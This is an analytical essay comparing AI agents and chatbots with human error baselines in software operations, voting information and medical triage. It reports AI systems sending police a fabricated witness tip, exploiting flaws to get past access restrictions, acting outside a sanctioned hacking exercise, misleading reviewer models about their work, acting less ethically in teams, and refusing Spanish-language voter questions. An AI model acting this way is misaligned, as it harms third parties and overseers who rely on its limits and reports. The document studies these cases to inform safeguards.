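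A second dispute, about outages on Amazon's shopping site, followed in March. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates the company's rebuttals to 20 February and 11 March. In the second, Amazon said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied adding new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The denial is consistent with the February statement if the peer review applies to everyone with access to production systems, whatever tools they use.

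### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

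The instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Most people given the same instructions would probably have understood that they shouldn't pose as a murder witness. Employers can leave much unsaid because they expect employees to have this kind of judgement, but they can't yet expect it of every agent.

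The tip did little harm. The website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The delay in detecting and reporting the tip was more worrying. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

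Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also said it was changing how it trains its models.

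A human baseline based on total harm might not have required this decision, since one more false tip makes almost no difference to a police force that presumably receives many useless ones from the public. The best achievable standard explains the decision better, because Anthropic could have tested the model on copies of web pages, or blocked it from submitting forms, and still learned most of what it wanted to. Customers who let an agent use the web may not have those options, because the task is often to submit a form. They could still require the agent to get a person's approval before it sends anything to a police force, a court or a hospital.

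### What the employee comparison leaves out

All copies of an AI agent share the same faults, so a company that finds a serious fault may have to withdraw or restrict every copy at once, whereas an employer can fire one person and keep the other employees.

Copies of a model can share a fault without all acting on it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases were off, so this rate does not apply to ordinary use. But the result does show how a company could miss a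 shared fault, because someone who ran the exercise once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while 1,000 runs would have produced about 200 incidents.

Shared faults also weaken checking. Suppose a second engineer would catch 90% of the 30 errors in the first example, leaving 3. If the reviewer is instead another copy of the agent and shares its blind spot for half of the errors, it misses those 15 and 1 or 2 of the others, leaving 16 or 17. Greenblatt found that a separate copy did help as a reviewer, but that agents' descriptions of their work sometimes misled it, occasionally even when he had told it exactly what kind of cheating to look for. A different company's model, or a simple program that blocks deletions without a backup, is less likely to fail the same way.

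Agents that pass a test alone can also behave worse in a group. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues compared single agents with teams on 12 business and software tasks. On every task, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics. In one task, about a bank that wanted to earn more from its loans, a single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on scales from 0 to 1, while a team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. Agents with narrow roles often ignored the wider problem, and some didn't answer emails from agents that raised ethical concerns.

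Shen and colleagues conclude that safety results for a single agent do not show that a team is safe. The gap between single-agent and team results depended heavily on the model, and was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.1. They had no human teams do the tasks, so the results don't show whether people would have done better. The business scenarios came from cases in which American authorities had taken action against real companies, which means many people had already given in to the same temptations.

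The faster an agent works, the less time people have to notice a fault before it affects many changes. At 100,000 changes a month, an agent whose fault went unnoticed for as long as the police tip did would make about 240,000 changes before anyone found it, while the engineers would have made 24,000 in the same time. A company can compensate by making the agent pause after a set number of deletions, or by letting it change only a small part of the system each day.

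People in some jobs also need a licence and can lose it, and in Pennsylvania someone who pretends to have information about a crime can face a criminal charge. These penalties give people a reason to be careful that a model does not have. The difference is smaller in software, where most engineers need no licence and their employer usually pays for their mistakes, and larger in medicine or law. A regulator that lets an agent replace a licensed person in those fields has to decide which company is responsible for the agent's errors and whether a poor record can end its permission to practise.

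These differences are reasons to decide separately about each kind of action, as Utah could do with each kind of drug. An agent that drafts changes for a person to approve, or makes changes the company can easily reverse, could reasonably start work once it does as well as the engineers. For permanent deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, a good error rate is weaker evidence that the agent is ready, because one shared fault could do a lot of damage before anyone corrected it. The company in the first example should therefore require the backup and start well below 100,000 changes a month.

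### Missing data on human error

Even the comparison of error rates is uncertain. Four errors in one month are compatible with a true human rate between about 1 and 10 per 10,000 changes. The agent's 30 errors give a narrower range, from 2 to 4.3, so most of the uncertainty is about the human rate. If the true rates are 4 for people and 3 for the agent, the company would have to record errors by both for almost three years to have a good chance of showing that the agent is better. Ten similar companies could do it in about four months by pooling their records.

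Companies already have some of the data they need to measure how often people make mistakes. Amazon, for example, has reviewed operational failures for more than two decades through a process it calls Correction of Error. Companies could calculate a human error rate by combining such reviews with logs of every software change, provided the logs record who or what made each change and with which permissions. They could also count how often someone restores a backup, since many mistakes never become serious enough for a formal review.

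Comparing an agent's error rate with that of human engineers requires detecting errors equally thoroughly in both, which doesn't happen at present. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million records flagged. The company had already identified four incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems, and it found no others as serious. No employer could review everything its staff had done this thoroughly, and few employees would accept it. If a company detects 90% of an agent's errors but only 30% of its engineers', and the agent's true error rate is 3 per 10,000 while the engineers' is 4, it would record 2.7 for the agent and 1.2 for the engineers. It might then reject the agent even though the agent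 is safer.

A trial would avoid much of this problem. The company could randomly assign similar tasks to engineers and agents, give both the same permissions and backups, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing who did the work. The reviewers should check the work again several months later, because some faults only appear in use. They should also compare what each engineer or agent claimed to have finished with what worked, which would show whether people oversell their work as often as Shah suspects.

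Rare misconduct needs a different method, because an ordinary trial might not include any cases. Researchers could pay people to do the tasks in which agents have misbehaved, using simulated websites and networks so that nobody gets hurt. For example, they could give 43 security specialists the exercise that Mythos 5 attempted. If none of them went outside the exercise's limits, the upper bound on the human rate would be about 7%, by the rule of three. The model's rate is probably between 11% and 35%, so even this small study could show that people overstep less often. If eight or nine specialists went outside the limits as the model did, Shah's view of human employees would look much more plausible.

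## Whether to deploy AI systems that give advice

Mistaken advice from an AI system causes harm only if somebody acts on it. The effect of advice therefore depends on who asks, what they would have done otherwise and whether they follow it.

Suppose people choose correctly a share *b* of the time without the AI, and the AI's answers are correct a share *q* of the time. If people adopt its answers a share *f* of the time, whether right or wrong, the share who choose correctly is

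(1 − *f*) × *b* + *f* × *q* = *b* + *f* × (*q* − *b*).

If 60% of people would choose correctly on their own, the AI's advice is right 90% of the time, and half of people follow it, then 75% choose correctly. The AI helps only people who would be right less often without it, so the same chatbot can help a first-time voter and mislead someone who would otherwise have phoned the election office.

A regulator could compare the AI with a professional, an ordinary web search or no advice at all. Each is a human baseline with a different value of *b*. The regulator could also count the AI's errors against the correct official answer, regardless of how well people do.

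### Seven chatbots on how to vote

Before the November 2026 US elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI products common voter questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were outdated or misstated a fact, and that 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

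About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Assuming the researchers asked every product equally often, the other four products (Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search) averaged about 7%.

An earlier test, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), found a similar share of wrong answers. Of the responses to general questions in English, 6% were inaccurate, 6% were outdated, and another 16% were incomplete or unclear. ISD thought all of the inaccurate and outdated responses could seriously mislead a voter, while fewer than half of the wrong answers in Gardner's figures were that serious.

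Both tests compared answers with correct information, and neither measured how often people get the same questions wrong. The table shows why that matters, on the assumption that voters follow whatever they are told. Its figures for voters without AI are invented.

| What the voter would do otherwise | Misled without AI, per 1,000 | Misled with AI, per 1,000 | Effect of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
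| Phone the election office | 20 | 59 | 39 more |
| Search the web | 40 | 59 | 19 more |
| Rely on memory | 150 | 59 | 91 fewer |

If all users would otherwise have either searched the web or relied on memory, the AI would mislead fewer people overall as long as more than about 17% would have relied on memory. But someone who bothers to ask a chatbot would probably have looked the answer up without one, so a web search seems the fairest of the three human comparisons.

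Researchers could get the missing figures by phoning election offices with the same questions and by randomly assigning voters to use a chatbot, a search engine or neither. About 800 people in each group would give them a good chance of distinguishing a 5.9% rate of misleading answers from a 3% rate. But they would have to decide what counts as an ordinary search, since two of the seven products Gardner describes are part of Google Search.

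Developers don't have to wait for that research before making obvious corrections. States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 AI responses and found that fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website. Adding a link would take little work. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a partnership with an outside organisation, Democracy Works, to display voting locations and registration rules when people ask about them. Under Hand's reasoning about the tugboat radios, a court could ask why a rival developer had not done the same.

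An AI system could also reduce its errors by refusing to answer. In Gardner's figures, 32% of answers to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A test that counted only wrong answers would give a product a better score for leaving Spanish speakers without advice.

### Chatbots on how urgently to see a doctor

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health product on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, and compared its answers with those of three physicians. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), the product advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

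Those 64 responses came from four cases, two about asthma and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of textbook emergencies such as strokes, the product made no such errors in 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay treatment in the cases the product missed, but they did not give the test to other clinicians.

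The format of the test also affects the result. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four cases to six other models. The models understated the urgency in 17% of responses when they had to choose one of four letters, as in the original test, and in 50% when they answered patient-style versions of the cases in their own words.

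In each of those free-text errors, the model had told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no such category, so the graders recorded "within 24–48 hours". Whether same-day advice is dangerous depends partly on whether the patient can see a doctor that day. Many answers also told the patient to check something and go to hospital if the result was worse than expected. A test that ends after one message can't show what would have happened next.

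Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a patient who described suicidal thoughts saw a banner offering crisis help in all 16 responses, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal test results. The developer could probably make the banner appear reliably at a modest cost, so a best achievable standard would require it even if human advisers were equally inconsistent.

*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compares AI with professionals on about 1,500 patients in emergency care. Nurses chose the same urgency level as physicians for 53.1% of the patients, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. Only ChatGPT therefore meets a baseline set by nurses. The study treated the physicians' choices as correct, so it can't show whether either system was better than a physician.

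Newer models still make mistakes. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk breathing problems, compared with 11 of 50 for Grok 4.1. With a sample of 50, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 19%.

### Why an accurate AI may not help its user

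All of these tests measure the AI alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people do with its help. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used one of three AI models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

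| | AI alone | People using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People using AI chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition. So the models helped people no more than a web search did, even though the models almost always identified a relevant condition when tested alone.

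Much of the loss happened during the conversation. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full description, but in only 66–73% of conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the user's first message left out important information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later.

Participants also had trouble recognising the right answer when they got it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and the conditions participants finally listed were correct only slightly more often. The models' inconsistent advice was also part of the problem. Two users described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

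In the formula, *q* has to be the accuracy of the AI's answer to what the user typed, which may be much lower than its accuracy on a complete description. If *f* is also low, even a large improvement in the model changes few decisions. A developer could raise both by making the model ask about missing symptoms and finish with one clear recommendation.

The three models are now old, and newer ones may do this better. But neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients reliably predicted how real participants would do, so a developer that claims its latest model has solved the problem should repeat the experiment with people.

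### Kenyan clinicians with an AI assistant

Trained users should find it easier to judge an AI's advice. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an assistant, AI Consult, which reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and often work without a doctor. Clinicians who use the assistant should be compared with the same kind of clinician working without it.

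Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits, comparing those where clinicians had an AI assistant with those where they did not. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the assistant. Several of the researchers worked for Penda Health, which runs the clinics, or for OpenAI, whose model the assistant used.

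In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues gave the assistant to 52 of 103 clinical officers and compared patient outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the assistant and 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but this difference could be due to chance.

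The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. Officers with the assistant saw 93% of the trial's patients at one clinic and 13% at another. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Reviewers did find better diagnoses, notes and treatment plans in the records of officers who had the assistant.

Fewer errors may not visibly improve patients' health, because most people who visit a clinic recover anyway. Suppose treatment fails for 20 of every 1,000 patients, clinicians' errors cause half of those failures, and the assistant prevents 15% of the failures caused by errors. Failures would fall to 18.5 per 1,000, and a trial would need about 130,000 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably.

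Clinicians often disregarded good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Requiring them to follow every warning would bring more of the benefit, but they would also have to follow the 42 bad ones.

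The assistant's model fees came to about 4 cents per patient. Korom and colleagues estimate that the assistant prevents one treatment error for about every 14 visits, or about 56 cents per error prevented, excluding training and maintenance. At that price, a best achievable standard would put pressure on clinics without such an assistant as well as on its developer. But the trial was too small to rule out rare harm, so a clinic that adopts the assistant should keep checking for cases where its advice made treatment worse.

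### Anthropic's standard of conduct for Claude

A developer can also set the standard for an AI adviser's behaviour above what people normally do. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company uses it in training. Under its "exemplary professional" test, Claude should consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways its situation differs from theirs.

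This is a human baseline, but it is much higher than the average professional's standard. The constitution's standard of honesty is higher than what most people expect of each other. According to a line quoted in *Listing the virtues from Claude's "Constitution"*, Claude should not tell even white lies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, supports a strict rule but acknowledges that many good people tell white lies more freely.

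A practical reason for the stricter rule is that if a chatbot praises bad business plans to be kind, none of its millions of users can rely on its praise. A friend who does the same gives false encouragement to only one person.

However, an honest adviser can still be wrong, as when a model gives last year's voter registration deadline in good faith. The professional test is stricter, since an exemplary election clerk would check the date or send the caller to the official website. Claude's results on voting questions suggest that it did not always meet that standard.

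A published standard gives outsiders something to test. They could put Claude in situations where people often tell white lies and count how often it tells them. By the rule of three, 300 varied conversations without a white lie would support the claim that it tells them in fewer than 1% of such situations.

### Matching the comparator to the advice

| Comparator | Advice it suits | Main objection |
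|---|---|---|
| Professional | Advice that replaces a consultation | Many users could not have reached or afforded one |
| Web search | General information that users could look up | Search results increasingly contain AI answers too |
| No advice | Help for people who have no other source | Developers can easily exaggerate how many such people there are |
| Correct official answer | Deadlines, eligibility rules and other settled facts | It ignores the mistakes people make without the AI |

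Developers should have to correct any chatbot answer about voting rules that conflicts with the official one, because the right information exists and is easy to link to. A comparison with humans is still useful for deciding whether to withdraw a chatbot that makes some mistakes, since withdrawing it would help only if its users then found better information.

Health advice is harder to judge because one person using a chatbot may otherwise have spoken to a nurse, while another may have had no advice at all. A health service that wants to replace its telephone nurses with a chatbot should first randomly assign callers to a nurse or the chatbot, and compare how many emergencies reach hospital late and how many people go unnecessarily. In the meantime, it could offer the chatbot to callers who are about to give up waiting for a nurse, provided they keep their place in the queue.
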